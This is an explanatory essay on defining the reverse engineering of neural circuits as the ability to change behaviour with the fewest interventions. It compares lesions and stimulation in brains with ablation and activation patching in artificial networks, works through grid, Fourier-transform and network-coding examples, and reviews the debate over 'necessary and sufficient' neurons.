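# Minimal interventions and the reverse engineering of neural circuits, in brains and in artificial networks

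## Circuits, interventions and three meanings of "minimal"

Reverse engineering means working out, without the designer's plans, how a finished device works. Neuroscientists use the term for their attempts to explain how groups of nerve cells produce behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks, have adopted it for their own work. Neither field has a settled test for when reverse engineering is complete. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes one. Roughly, someone has reverse engineered a circuit when a short description of it lets them name the fewest changes that would make it behave in some other, chosen way.

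### Networks, circuits and simulations

A graph can represent either kind of network as a set of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges). Each node computes something from the values on its incoming edges and sends the result along its outgoing edges. In a brain, the nodes might be single neurons and the edges the synapses between them, or the nodes might be parts of one neuron or whole regions. Researchers can also choose nodes of different sizes in an artificial network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys units ranging from a single neuron, which here is one number in a long list, to an entire layer. Between these is the attention head, a component of a language model that moves information from one position in a text to another.

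The choice of grain affects which differences a graph can represent. Gurushankar and Grover discuss the brain's reward network, whose nodes are regions such as the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. Within the nucleus accumbens, experimenters have found a "hotspot" tied to addiction and a "coldspot" that reduces the response to addictive stimuli. A graph that treats the region as one node can't distinguish the two.

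A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. In the small, well-known circuit for the knee-jerk reflex, a sensory neuron from the stretched thigh muscle runs to the spinal cord and excites a motor neuron, which makes the same muscle contract. *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives an example from language models. After the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B with the help of "induction heads", attention heads that locate an earlier A and work with other heads that pick up whatever came after it. Researchers base claims about circuits on quite different kinds of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that "circuit" and "mechanism" stand for different quantities in different papers, which makes their results hard to compare.

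The input/output behaviour of a system is the mapping from every input it can receive to the output it produces. Reproducing this mapping does not explain how the system produces it. A printed multiplication table and a pocket calculator agree on every product up to 12 × 12, but the table stores the products while the calculator works them out. Damage reveals this difference, because a blot on the table spoils one product while a fault in the calculator's adding circuit spoils many.

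Gurushankar and Grover make the same point with cochlear implants, which aim to replace a damaged part of the hearing system with a device whose input/output behaviour is healthy. Building one requires knowing what the missing part computed, and much less about how it did so. Simulating every component separately does not obviously help either. They cite the theoretical neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who observe that anyone can simulate an artificial network completely, yet most machine-learning researchers would admit that they don't understand it.

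### Why observation falls short

A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, since low atmospheric pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Suppose pressure is low on 20 days in 100, and storms follow on 15 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. When the barometer reads low, the chance of a storm is 75 per cent. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand on randomly chosen days, storms will follow on about 19 per cent of them, the same as the overall rate.

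The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(storm | reading = low) for the probability of a storm given that one observes a low reading, and P(storm | do(reading = low)) for the probability given that one sets the reading to low. In Pearl's models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a term for everything the model leaves out. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with the chosen value, leaves the other equations unchanged and works out what follows. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it.

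Recordings of neurons have the barometer's weakness, and the encyclopedia's algebra shows how deep it goes. Read *X*, *Y* and *Z* as the firing rates of three neurons, with *U* and *V* as background noise, and suppose that

*Y* = *aX* + *U* and *Z* = *bX* + *cY* + *V*.

Here *X* drives *Y*, and both drive *Z*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Z* = *dX* + *W*, where *d* = *b* + *ac* and *W* = *cU* + *V*. Read causally, the new equation means that *Y* has no influence on *Z*, yet it fits every possible recording of the three neurons exactly as well as the old one. The two differ only in what happens when an experimenter intervenes on *Y*. Changing *Y* by one unit changes *Z* by *c* if the original equations are right, but doesn't change *Z* if the rewritten pair is right.

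The same problem arises in artificial networks, even though researchers can read every internal value without error. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as *Causality is Key* points out, it does not show whether altering that information would change the output. Researchers need an intervention to test that.

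### Clean and fat-handed interventions

An intervention, then, is a change that an experimenter makes inside a system, as opposed to a change in its input. The philosopher James Woodward has worked out what it takes for one to support a causal conclusion. Say that an experimenter injects current into neuron *X* to learn whether *X* drives neuron *Y*. Woodward's four conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, come to this:

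- The current alone fixes the activity of *X*, so that whatever normally drives *X* loses its hold.
- The current does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*. A drug trial without a placebo group breaks this rule, since the act of giving a pill can speed recovery even if the drug does nothing.
- Nothing that affects *Y* by some other path also governs the injection. An experimenter who checks the weather before setting the barometer breaks this one.
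- The other causes of *Y*, those off the path from the current through *X* to *Y*, keep the values they had.

Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes other things along with its target. Eberhardt and Scheines warn in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that their results do not hold for the "fat-hand" case, in which one act changes two variables together. This is a constant worry in brain research, since a drug can spread into neighbouring tissue and a surgeon's cut can sever fibres that only pass through the target area. In 1939 Klüver and Bucy reported that monkeys with damage to the temporal lobe and the amygdala lost their fear responses, but because the damage included both structures, it could not by itself show which of them the fear depended on.

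Eberhardt and Scheines also distinguish hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention completely determines its target, as when a coin toss decides which patients get a drug. A soft one influences the target but leaves its existing causes in place. For example, if people are given an extra $10,000 a year, their income still depends on their education and their parents. An experiment that uses a hard intervention on a variable can't reveal what normally drives that variable, because the intervention cuts the links from its usual causes. A soft intervention preserves those links, but it also preserves any misleading correlation that comes from a hidden common cause. Eberhardt and Scheines show that, with either kind, someone who may intervene on only one variable per experiment can need as many as *N* − 1 experiments to recover the causal links among *N* variables. Even that number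 depends on favorable assumptions, including that the system has no feedback loops, and brains have many.

### Intervening on brains and on artificial networks

The oldest way to intervene on a brain is the lesion, which permanently removes or destroys a part. Inactivation silences a part temporarily, by cooling it, injecting a drug or shining light on cells that carry light-sensitive proteins, so experimenters can compare the same animal before, during and after. Stimulation adds activity. Electrodes deliver current that excites whatever lies near the tip, and surgeons have implanted them in patients with severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction. Optogenetic stimulation uses light to excite a chosen type of neuron that has been genetically changed to respond to it, and mostly doesn't directly stimulate neighbouring cells of other types.

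In an artificial network, the closest equivalent of a lesion is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or another stand-in value. Activation patching uses a value from another run. In the procedure that *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes, a researcher runs the network on one input, stores one component's activation, substitutes it for that component's activation on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. If the stored activation comes from "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the other input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a shift from "Paris" towards "Rome" suggests that the component carries something about the landmark. Weight editing changes the stored numbers that set the strength of the connections, so it affects how the network processes every later input until someone changes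 them back.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) classifies such operations as hard or soft. Setting a neuron to zero is hard, while replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler formula that still depends on their inputs is soft. Researchers make many kinds of causal interventions in brains too, so *Mechanistic?* overstates the difference when it says that artificial networks, unlike the human brain, allow rigorous study because researchers can intervene on them causally. The advantage of artificial networks is precision, since software can set exactly one number and then run exactly the same input again.

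### Lazebnik's radio

The test that Gurushankar and Grover propose comes from a joke about a radio. Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in his field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but he felt they understood their subject less and less. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined his colleagues trying to fix the broken transistor radio his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred parts, roughly the number of molecules in a reasonably complex cell signalling pathway.

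The biologists obtain a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and start removing them one at a time. A lucky researcher pulls out a wire and the music stops. The wire is the only link to a long extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component, or Mic. Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that the radio needs, names it the Really Important Component, or Ric, and shows that the radio plays without Mic. The quarrel lasts until somebody discovers a switch whose position determines which of the two the radio needs. Each removal was a sound experiment, but its result held for only one position of a switch that nobody knew about.

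Lazebnik then asks whether all this knowledge would help to repair the radio. If a part has visibly burnt out, yes. If the trouble is that several adjustable parts are out of tune, which shows neither in their looks nor in their connections, the biologists have next to no chance, and an ordinary repairman would manage. Lazebnik puts the difference down to language: engineers have a standard notation that records the key values of each component, where biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows. (His own radio stayed broken, he says, partly because its diagram was lost.)

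Gurushankar and Grover take from the essay the principle that understanding a system means being able to fix it. The burnt part is an awkward case for the simple form of this principle, because someone can fix the radio by replacing the part and learn very little. It is much harder to produce any of a range of chosen behaviours, each with the fewest possible changes, and replacing parts will not achieve that.

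Brown (2014) drew a different standard from the same story. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the engineer understands the radio once they have a diagram good enough to reproduce its function. In Brown's parable, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with faulty displays and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She is right, but she still has no idea how a video card works. Jonas and Kording later tried neuroscience's methods on a real microprocessor, with similarly discouraging results.

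### Three meanings of "minimal"

A minimal intervention changes as little as possible, but that can mean at least three things in this literature, and a toy network is enough to show the differences. The network has one input, one main output and three nodes in between, *P*, *Q* and *R*. A signal can reach the main output through *P* and then *Q*, or through *R* alone, and either route is enough to make that output fire. *R* also drives a second output.

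"Minimal" can mean changing the fewest sites, a site being one place in the network where somebody intervenes. To stop the main output from firing without touching the input or the output itself, somebody has to block both routes, for instance by silencing *R* and *P*, so the minimum is two sites. This count matters to surgeons because each site may require another operation.

"Minimal" can also describe the smallest circuit that keeps the main output firing when the rest of the network is removed. In the toy network, everything between input and output can be removed except *R*, so researchers call *R* alone a sufficient circuit. The pair *P* and *Q* is also sufficient, and it is minimal in the strict sense that neither node can then be removed, but it is not the minimum because *R* is smaller. Work on artificial networks mostly aims for this kind of minimality. Mueller and colleagues describe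 the aim as finding which nodes of the full computation graph to keep in a simpler causal one. This count should not be confused with the number of changes needed to abolish the behaviour, since in the toy network one node is enough to preserve it but abolishing it takes two changes.

In the remaining sense, a minimal intervention is the one that least disturbs everything else. Silencing *R* also shuts down the second output, whereas cutting only the connection from *R* to the main output leaves the second one working. Both plans also silence *P*, so each involves two sites, and the number of sites gives no reason to prefer either. In language models, the same concern arises with steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a vector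 which improves one behaviour may make the text less coherent or activate an unintended feature elsewhere. Minimizing disturbance can also conflict with minimizing the number of sites. Gurushankar and Grover concede that a diffuse treatment from outside the skull may sometimes be preferable to a precise implant, which carries a risk of infection and may later have to be removed.

Their 2021 definition uses the first sense, changing the fewest sites. It takes disturbance to the rest of the system into account only to the extent that the description of the desired input/output behaviour rules it out.

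## Reverse engineering as the ability to change behaviour with the fewest interventions

Neuroscientists had standards for understanding a brain before Gurushankar and Grover proposed theirs. The cognitive scientist David Marr wanted answers at three levels: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its hardware carries out that procedure. Jonas and Kording, who examined the MOS 6502 microprocessor while it ran three video games, hoped for an account that would lead towards an engineer's description of the chip, with its adders and memory. Gurushankar and Grover consider Marr's levels useful but too vague to quantify reverse engineering.

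Their alternative requires both a short description and the fewest interventions. A good model includes only what is essential, so a shorter description that still works shows greater understanding. Woodward emphasized intervention earlier, arguing that an explanation should also cover how a system behaves after somebody interferes with it.

### The system and a single change to it

Gurushankar and Grover define a computational system as a finite network of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node stores one symbol from a fixed set of numbers, called the alphabet, which includes zero. At each time step, a node reads the symbols stored in the nodes that connect to it, its own stored symbol and at most one symbol of outside input. It computes a function of these and replaces its stored symbol with the result. Some of the nodes are output nodes, and the first nonzero symbols they produce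 make up the system's output, so zero represents no output. The wiring and the functions together are the system's "source code".

Suppose three nodes, *A*, *B* and *C*, form a chain and all start at zero. *A* copies the input, *B* doubles what *A* held one step earlier, and *C*, the output node, adds one to what *B* held one step earlier, unless that was zero. If the input is 3, *A* holds 3 after one step, *B* holds 6 after two, and *C* produces 7 after three. For any input *n* other than zero, the output is 2*n* + 1.

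A single intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. If *B* triples instead of doubling at the second step, the output for an input of 3 becomes 10. This definition is broader than that of intervention in Pearl's models because the change can be hard or soft: the new function need not be a fixed value.

The pairing of a node with a moment comes from the model in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019), by Praveen Venkatesh, Sanghamitra Dutta and Grover. They "unroll" a network in time, so that each node appears once for every time step and every connection runs from one step to the next. A network with loops can then be represented as a graph without any. Nodes in this model can generate random noise and send a different signal along each outgoing connection. In the 2021 model, every node downstream reads the same stored symbol, and this difference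 causes a problem in one of the examples below.

### The agent and its limits

A target in this scheme is a class of behaviours, any of which is acceptable. Someone treating addiction, for instance, might accept any behaviour of the reward network in which the addictive stimulus no longer brings a reward. The classes may overlap, and a class can consist of all behaviours close enough to some ideal.

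The agent, a person or a machine, receives the source code and a list of targets, *H*. From these it must produce a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, with a description of at most *M* bits. Given a target's label, this program must output the smallest set of interventions that brings the system's behaviour into the target class, or "no solution" if no set of *L* or fewer interventions can do so. The program may make up to *Q* queries to an oracle, an idealised experiment that takes a proposed set of interventions and returns only whether the resulting behaviour belongs to a given class. An agent whose program succeeds on every target has (*H*, *L*, *M*, *Q*)-reverse engineered the system.

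The limit *M* is meant to exclude lookup tables. With unlimited storage, an agent could try every combination of changes in advance, record what each one does and retrieve the right entry. A network of 100 nodes that runs for 50 steps has 5,000 combinations of node and moment, which give about 12.5 million pairs and 20.8 billion triples, even before counting the possible new functions. A program with a tight limit on its length can't store all this, so it has to exploit some regularity in the network. Gurushankar and Grover take the idea from economists' work on bounded rationality, which studies decision-makers with limited memory and computing power. They require a complete program because an informal summary could hide how much encoding and decoding it needs.

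Demanding the smallest set of changes rules out another shortcut, which is to install a new circuit without knowing how the old one worked, as the designer of a cochlear implant can. In the 100-node network, that could mean changing all 5,000 functions. To find the smallest set, the agent has to know which routes the signals take and what happens to them on the way. It also has to rule out smaller sets, since "change these three nodes" is correct only if no two changes would be enough. Gurushankar and Grover mention epilepsy research that similarly aims to cut as few links as possible, though they see no natural reason to limit the cuts in artificial networks.

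Without the limit *Q*, a program could stay within the limit on length and still succeed by trial and error. A program that tries each change on its own, then every pair, and stops at the first success needs only a few lines, however large the network. With a small *Q*, the program must narrow the possibilities to a handful before it tests any of them. *L* sets how much the agent claims to know. An agent with *L* = 1 claims to know which targets a single change can reach and where to make that change, but claims nothing about targets that need more than one.

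None of these numbers limits how long the program may run. If *M* is large enough to hold the source code, the program can contain a copy of the network and simulate one set of changes after another without using the oracle. *M* therefore has to be well below the length of the source code, which may be impossible for a very regular network, because its source code is also short. Gurushankar and Grover say that one could limit computation instead of memory, which would prevent this search.

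They acknowledge that giving the agent the source code concedes a lot. In a brain, obtaining it might require noiseless measurements everywhere, and current techniques are very far from that. They defend the assumption by pointing out that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has been growing exponentially, and that noisy or partial data would only make the task harder. Even with the source code, they prove that no program can do the agent's job for every system with an infinite alphabet. Experimenters today work under much worse conditions. According to De, Kiani and Mazzucato (2025), in *Towards model-based design of causal manipulations of brain circuits*, experimenters still choose where to stimulate by laborious trial and error, which becomes unfeasible for sequences of stimulation at several sites. Stimulating a good site must also produce a response that is both significant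 and intended.

### Networks that someone can reverse engineer

Gurushankar and Grover's simplest worked example is an *N* × *N* grid. A message enters at the corner (0, 0) and travels along the diagonal to the opposite corner. Each target specifies a different destination node. The program starts at the new destination and repeatedly reduces the larger coordinate by one until the two coordinates are equal. For the destination (5, 2), it lists the nodes (5, 2), (4, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 2).

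That makes four nodes, but Gurushankar and Grover give the number as |*i* − *j*|, which here is 3. Three is correct under their model because the node (2, 2) lies on the diagonal and stores the message as it passes, so (3, 2) can read it without any change to (2, 2). Only the three nodes off the diagonal need new functions. No shorter route exists, because each step along a row or column changes the difference between the coordinates by only one. If *L* were 2, the program would have to output "no solution".

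When *N* is 1,000, a table would need an entry for each of a million possible destinations, while the rule needs only the two coordinates, at 10 bits each, and a few fixed instructions. Gurushankar and Grover therefore say that the memory grows with the logarithm of *N*. But this is the memory that the program uses while it runs, whereas their definition limits the length of the program's description. Because the grid's source code is short, a short program could contain it and search through every set of changes. Only a limit on working memory would exclude such a program.

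The rule is less obvious for the fast Fourier transform. A Fourier transform converts *N* numbers, such as successive readings of a sound wave, into *N* others that describe the frequencies in the wave. The fast version does this in stages, and at each stage every node in one column passes its number to two nodes in the next. Eight inputs take three stages. Changing an output node affects one output, changing a node one column earlier affects two, changing a node two columns earlier affects four, and changing an input node affects all eight. Gurushankar and Grover choose as targets the subsets of outputs that somebody might want to change without changing the rest.

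Eight outputs have 255 non-empty subsets, but a single change can produce only 15 of them: eight single outputs, four pairs, two groups of four and the complete set. The program first counts the outputs in the target. If the number isn't a power of two, it returns "no solution". If the number is 2^*k*, the program picks one of the outputs, steps back *k* columns and uses its only query to check the node it has reached, because the right number of outputs may still be the wrong combination. In the usual layout, outputs 0 and 4 draw on the same two nodes in the previous column, so one change can alter exactly those two, but outputs 0 and 1 share no nodes there. The program considers only single changes, so it returns "no solution" for outputs 0, 1 and 4 together, although two changes would be enough.

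### Changing a link or changing a node

The example that fits the definition least well comes from network coding, a technique for sending several messages over shared links. Two bits, *a* and *b*, must both reach two destinations, but each link can carry only one bit. The first destination receives *a* directly along a top link, and the second receives *b* directly along a bottom link. Both recover the other bit using a single middle link, which carries the XOR of the two bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they are the same). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the middle link carries 1. The first destination receives *a* = 1 and an XOR of 1, so it can compute that *b* is 0.

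To disturb only the first destination, Gurushankar and Grover choose the top link; to disturb only the second, the bottom link; and to disturb both, the middle link. Flipping the bit on the top link makes the first destination receive 0 for *a* and work out 1 for *b*, so it gets both wrong, while the second destination gets both right. Flipping the bit on the middle link leaves each destination with the correct value for the bit it received directly and the wrong value for the other.

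However, their definition allows changes to nodes and doesn't mention changes to links. Changing the node at the start of the top link wouldn't have the same effect, because every node that reads it gets the same stored symbol. The wrong *a* would also enter the middle link, and both destinations would end up with it. One could instead change the first destination, or add a relay node along the top link and change that. Either would still be one intervention, but at a different place from the one Gurushankar and Grover name. The mismatch is smaller in the earlier model, where each link can carry its own signal, because changing a node's function can alter the signal on one outgoing link without changing the others.

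Like the nodes of the 2021 model, each neuron in an artificial network sends the same activation along all its outgoing connections, scaled by a different weight on each. This mattered to Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, a companion study on which Grover also worked. They wanted to correct an unwanted bias in a network with minimal interventions while affecting its other functions as little as possible. Brain recordings that cover enough of the reward network at once are rare, so they used artificial networks trained on biased data as a stand-in. They measured how much information each neuron carried about a protected attribute, such as race or gender, and multiplied this by the size of the weight on each outgoing connection to give that connection a value. They found that deleting connections with higher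 values reduced the bias at the output more.

The middle link shows why such measurements need care. If *a* and *b* are independent coin tosses, their XOR is 1 half the time whatever *a* is, so a recording from the middle link alone correlates with neither message, yet a change there spoils the output at both destinations. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore count a signal as informative if it adds information about the message once other signals from the same stage are known. They also give two cases in which this measure would mislead. In the first, a neuron may carry a lot of information about the attribute while all its outgoing weights are zero, so deleting it changes nothing. In the second, a neuron carries no information about a message *M*, which is 0 or 1, but controls whether *M* gets through. Suppose its value *W* is 0 half the time and −2 the rest, and the next neuron outputs *M*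 + *W* or zero, whichever is larger. *M* then gets through only when *W* is 0, but if the neuron carrying *W* is deleted, *M* always gets through.

### The reward network with numbers

An agent with the source code knows what function every node computes. Neuroscientists mostly don't know this about the brain's reward network, though they know a good deal about which places in it affect which others. For example, the chemical messenger dopamine appears to reinforce rewarding behaviour when it reaches the core of the nucleus accumbens, while in the shell, where the addiction hotspot lies, its effects can be rewarding or aversive. Gurushankar and Grover use a small invented model of the hotspot and coldspot to show that knowledge of this kind does not determine the smallest intervention.

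In the model, the nucleus accumbens sends one output to the prefrontal cortex and another to the orbitofrontal cortex, the region just above the eyes. Each output depends on a signal from the hotspot and one from the coldspot. The aim is to reduce both outputs to (1 − γ) times the hotspot signal. If the hotspot signal is 10 and γ is 0.4, both outputs should be 6.

Suppose first that each output is the hotspot signal minus the coldspot signal. A coldspot signal of 4 then makes both outputs 6. Separate nodes in the coldspot feed the two outputs, but both nodes get their signal from a common ancestor, so one change to that ancestor is enough.

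Now suppose the output to the orbitofrontal cortex is a ratio, hotspot divided by coldspot. A coldspot signal of 4 still gives the prefrontal cortex 6, but gives the orbitofrontal cortex 2.5. To make the ratio 6, the coldspot signal has to be about 1.67, which would raise the difference sent to the prefrontal cortex to 8.33. No single value works for both, so the solution takes two changes within the coldspot, one for each output.

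In both versions the hotspot raises the outputs and the coldspot lowers them. An experimenter who stimulated or silenced each part and noted only whether the outputs rose or fell would get the same results from both, and could not tell whether the treatment needs one site or two. Measuring how much the outputs change could distinguish the two versions. If both signals double, from 10 and 4 to 20 and 8, the difference doubles from 6 to 12 but the ratio stays at 2.5.

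Measuring outputs at a single level of activity can still mislead. When the hotspot signal is about 4.17, a coldspot signal of 1.67 gives 2.5 by either subtraction or division, which is the required 60 per cent. Anyone who tested the treatment only at that level would conclude that one change is enough in both versions. The definition avoids this error because a target is a class of complete input/output mappings, so a solution has to work for every input.

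The one-change solution also requires a connection that brings the altered ancestor information about the hotspot signal, a condition that Gurushankar and Grover leave unstated. The coldspot signal has to be 4 when the hotspot signal is 10, but 8 when it is 20. The ancestor's output must therefore vary with the hotspot signal, and a node can only compute with signals that reach it. For the ratio, the required coldspot signal is 1/(1 − γ), which stays at 1.67 whatever the hotspot signal is, so a device that held the coldspot signal constant would be enough for that output.

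### Cases that strain the definition

Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that their discrete-time model is crude and that a realistic one might have to account for surgical difficulty. They do not discuss the problems below, which arise from applying the definition literally.

Lesions are the first difficulty. Because an intervention lasts for one time step, destroying a single node during a run of 1,000 steps counts as 1,000 interventions, whereas altering 20 different nodes for one step each counts as 20. A surgeon would consider the lesion the smaller intervention. Inputs can have any finite length, so there may be no longest run. A permanent lesion would then have no finite count, and no value of *L* would allow it. The same is true of a permanently implanted electrode, the kind of treatment that motivated the definition.

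In the reward network, Gurushankar and Grover in fact count locations, without multiplying by the number of steps. The grid avoids the problem only because its output is the first symbol to arrive. Redirecting a 100-symbol message to (5, 2) would take 300 interventions, because each of the three nodes would need its new function for 100 steps. One could instead count each node once, however long the change lasts. That would suit surgery better, but a brief pulse of light and a lifelong implant would then count as equally small interventions.

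The definition also counts a change as one intervention however complicated it is. In the chain described earlier, *C* receives 2*n* and can easily recover *n* from it, so one new function at *C* can produce almost any behaviour, such as outputting the square of *n*, the *n*th prime number, or the same number every time. With an infinite alphabet, a single symbol could encode a whole chess position, and the new function could be a chess program. This amounts to replacing the whole system with one intervention, which the requirement to make the fewest changes should have prevented. In the toy network with the nodes *P*, *Q* and *R*, stopping the main output required intervening at two sites only because changing the output node was not allowed, and the 2021 definition has no such rule.

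The trick doesn't always work. In the grid, the node (5, 2) can read only its neighbours, which have no message to pass on until someone routes it to them. An output node of the eight-point Fourier transform receives only two numbers, which generally aren't enough to reconstruct the eight inputs. So the count measures something about networks in which information is spread out, but much less about networks in which everything converges on one final node.

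One could fix this by penalising the length of the new function's description, forbidding changes to the output nodes, or allowing only a fixed set of changes, such as silencing a node or holding it at a constant value. The last option seems the most natural for brains, since an electrode cannot make a group of neurons compute an arbitrary function. But it would rule out some solutions. In the reward network, for example, the one-change solution would no longer be available, because holding the coldspot at a constant value could not make it follow the hotspot.

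The number of interventions also depends on how finely we divide the network. If the nucleus accumbens is a single node, one new function can give both cortical regions the right output. If the hotspot and coldspot are separate nodes, the answer is one or two. If every neuron is a node, it could be thousands, although one electrode might reach many of them at once. Circuit research on artificial networks has a related problem. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* criticises one definition of a minimal circuit because a circuit that fails it can pass once we split a node into several, or remove edges instead of only nodes. We would expect a finer division to reveal more removable parts, which should make the circuit less likely to pass.

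An agent could also pass the test by luck, because the definition judges the program and not how the agent arrived at it. The network-coding example has only three targets, so its "summary" can be a table with three entries, and a limit on length does little to exclude a table that small. Someone who knew that each of the three links was the answer to one of the targets, and guessed which went with which, would be right one time in six. Nobody could guess correctly for all of the million destinations in the grid. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence when the targets are many and varied and the program is short.

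It therefore matters who chooses the targets. In Gurushankar and Grover's informal account the agent specifies them, but in the formal definition the agent receives them along with the source code. The formal version is safer, since an agent with a free choice could pick only targets it already knew how to reach. Gurushankar and Grover also observe that being able to steer a circuit to any behaviour demonstrates more than producing one desirable behaviour, and they leave it to the choice of *H* to capture the difference. A clinician who only wants to stop a patient's craving has a single target, so a program that always outputs the same node will pass if that node happens to be the right one, even if nobody knows why it works.

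## Necessity and sufficiency: what lesions and stimulation show in brains

Most experimental neuroscientists work much like a clinician with a single target and a single site. They choose a part of the brain, silence or stimulate it, and note whether one behaviour stops or starts. They usually call the part necessary for the behaviour if silencing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if stimulating it starts the behaviour.

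### Command neurons

By the 1970s, researchers who worked on invertebrates had found single neurons that set off a complete and often complex action when stimulated. They called these command neurons, but they disagreed about what a neuron had to do to qualify. Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss were studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal candidate, with connections to many other neurons and even to muscles. In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recalled that some of their colleagues called it a command neuron even though stimulating it never produced any behaviour and only altered activity that was already under way.

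Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which a command neuron is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour. In the first of their three tests, the experimenter records how the neuron fires when a stimulus arrives and the animal responds. Removing the neuron should then stop the stimulus from eliciting the response, and firing the neuron in its normal pattern should produce the complete response. If a group of neurons passes these tests together but its members fail them individually, the group is a "command system". A member that produces part of the behaviour when it fires on its own is a "command element", and one that only alters what the others produce, like the giant neuron in *Aplysia*, is a "modulatory element".

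The tests rest on several assumptions. Suppose a puff of air makes an animal flee, but the animal no longer flees after an experimenter destroys neuron *N*. To conclude that *N* is necessary for fleeing, we have to assume that the damage was confined to *N* and didn't affect nearby fibres. We also have to assume that the animal is still strong enough to flee, and that the rest of its brain works as it did before, except that it no longer receives *N*'s signal. Finally, the test has to represent all the situations the claim covers, because an animal that ignores a puff of air may still flee from a shadow.

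Stimulation experiments require similar assumptions. The current has to excite *N* alone, and *N* has to fire roughly as it normally does. The response has to be the whole behaviour, not just a twitch that resembles the start of it. The rest of the brain has to be in a state that also occurs outside the experiment.

Even if all this holds, the two results do not establish necessity and sufficiency in the logical sense. In logic, *N* is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour never occurs without *N*, and sufficient if the behaviour always occurs when *N* is active. An experiment covers only the cases tested, so it supports only the claim that, under conditions *K*, removing *N* stops the behaviour or activating *N* produces it.

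The two tests can also give different results. In the toy network with the nodes *P*, *Q* and *R*, stimulating *R* makes the main output fire, but silencing *R* doesn't stop it, because the signal can still travel through *P* and *Q*. *R* is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The pair *P* and *R* passes both tests as a group, and so does the pair *Q* and *R*, so a behaviour can have more than one command system.

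In a draft commentary on the proposal, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1977) suggested shifting attention from the neuron to the behaviour. He called a behaviour "unisource" if an event in one small part of a system causes it whenever the rest of the system meets certain general conditions, and those conditions hold reasonably often. His example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs, which prints "PARENTHESIS ERROR IN STATEMENT 45". One routine might produce the words "PARENTHESIS ERROR IN STATEMENT", or a general routine might print "ERROR IN STATEMENT" while another supplies "PARENTHESIS". But a programmer would have no reason to write a routine just for parenthesis errors in statement 45, so the complete message never has a single source. A search for the command neuron behind a behaviour can likewise fail because several parts contribute to the behaviour.

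Very few neurons have been shown to be both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. The best-known difficult case is the Mauthner cell, a giant neuron that triggers fast escapes in fish. In *A convergent and essential interneuron pathway for Mauthner cell mediated escapes*, Lacoste, Schoppik and colleagues (2015) call it "command-like" and describe its firing as sufficient for escapes that begin very quickly. But fish repeatedly made some rapid escapes even after researchers destroyed the cell, which suggested that smaller neurons could drive them equally well.

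Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain*, examined the lesion more closely by destroying the cell body and then tracking both the fish's escapes and the state of the cell's axon, the long fibre that carries its signal. They concluded that removing this one neuron does permanently abolish an essential behaviour. If an axon can keep working after its cell body is gone, a lesion that spares the axon will make a necessary neuron look unnecessary.

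### The dispute over the words

The phrase "necessary and sufficient" appears in some 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to Nature's editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), which reported an argument by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara that biologists routinely misuse it. In logic, the phrase states an equivalence. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because every square has these properties and every polygon with them is a square. Biologists often call the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* necessary and sufficient for the retina. A retina can't develop without the gene, but other genes must contribute too, so the presence of *eyeless* doesn't guarantee a retina.

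The Yoshiharas object most to "sufficient". The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) quotes them as saying that activating one neuron may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to carry it out. They prefer "indispensable and inducing", or, for experiments with light, plain verbs such as "triggers" and "promotes". They also think the strict "necessary and sufficient" standard has done harm by disqualifying neurons like the Mauthner cell. The Neurocritic reports that, by their count, only three neurons meet the standard, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

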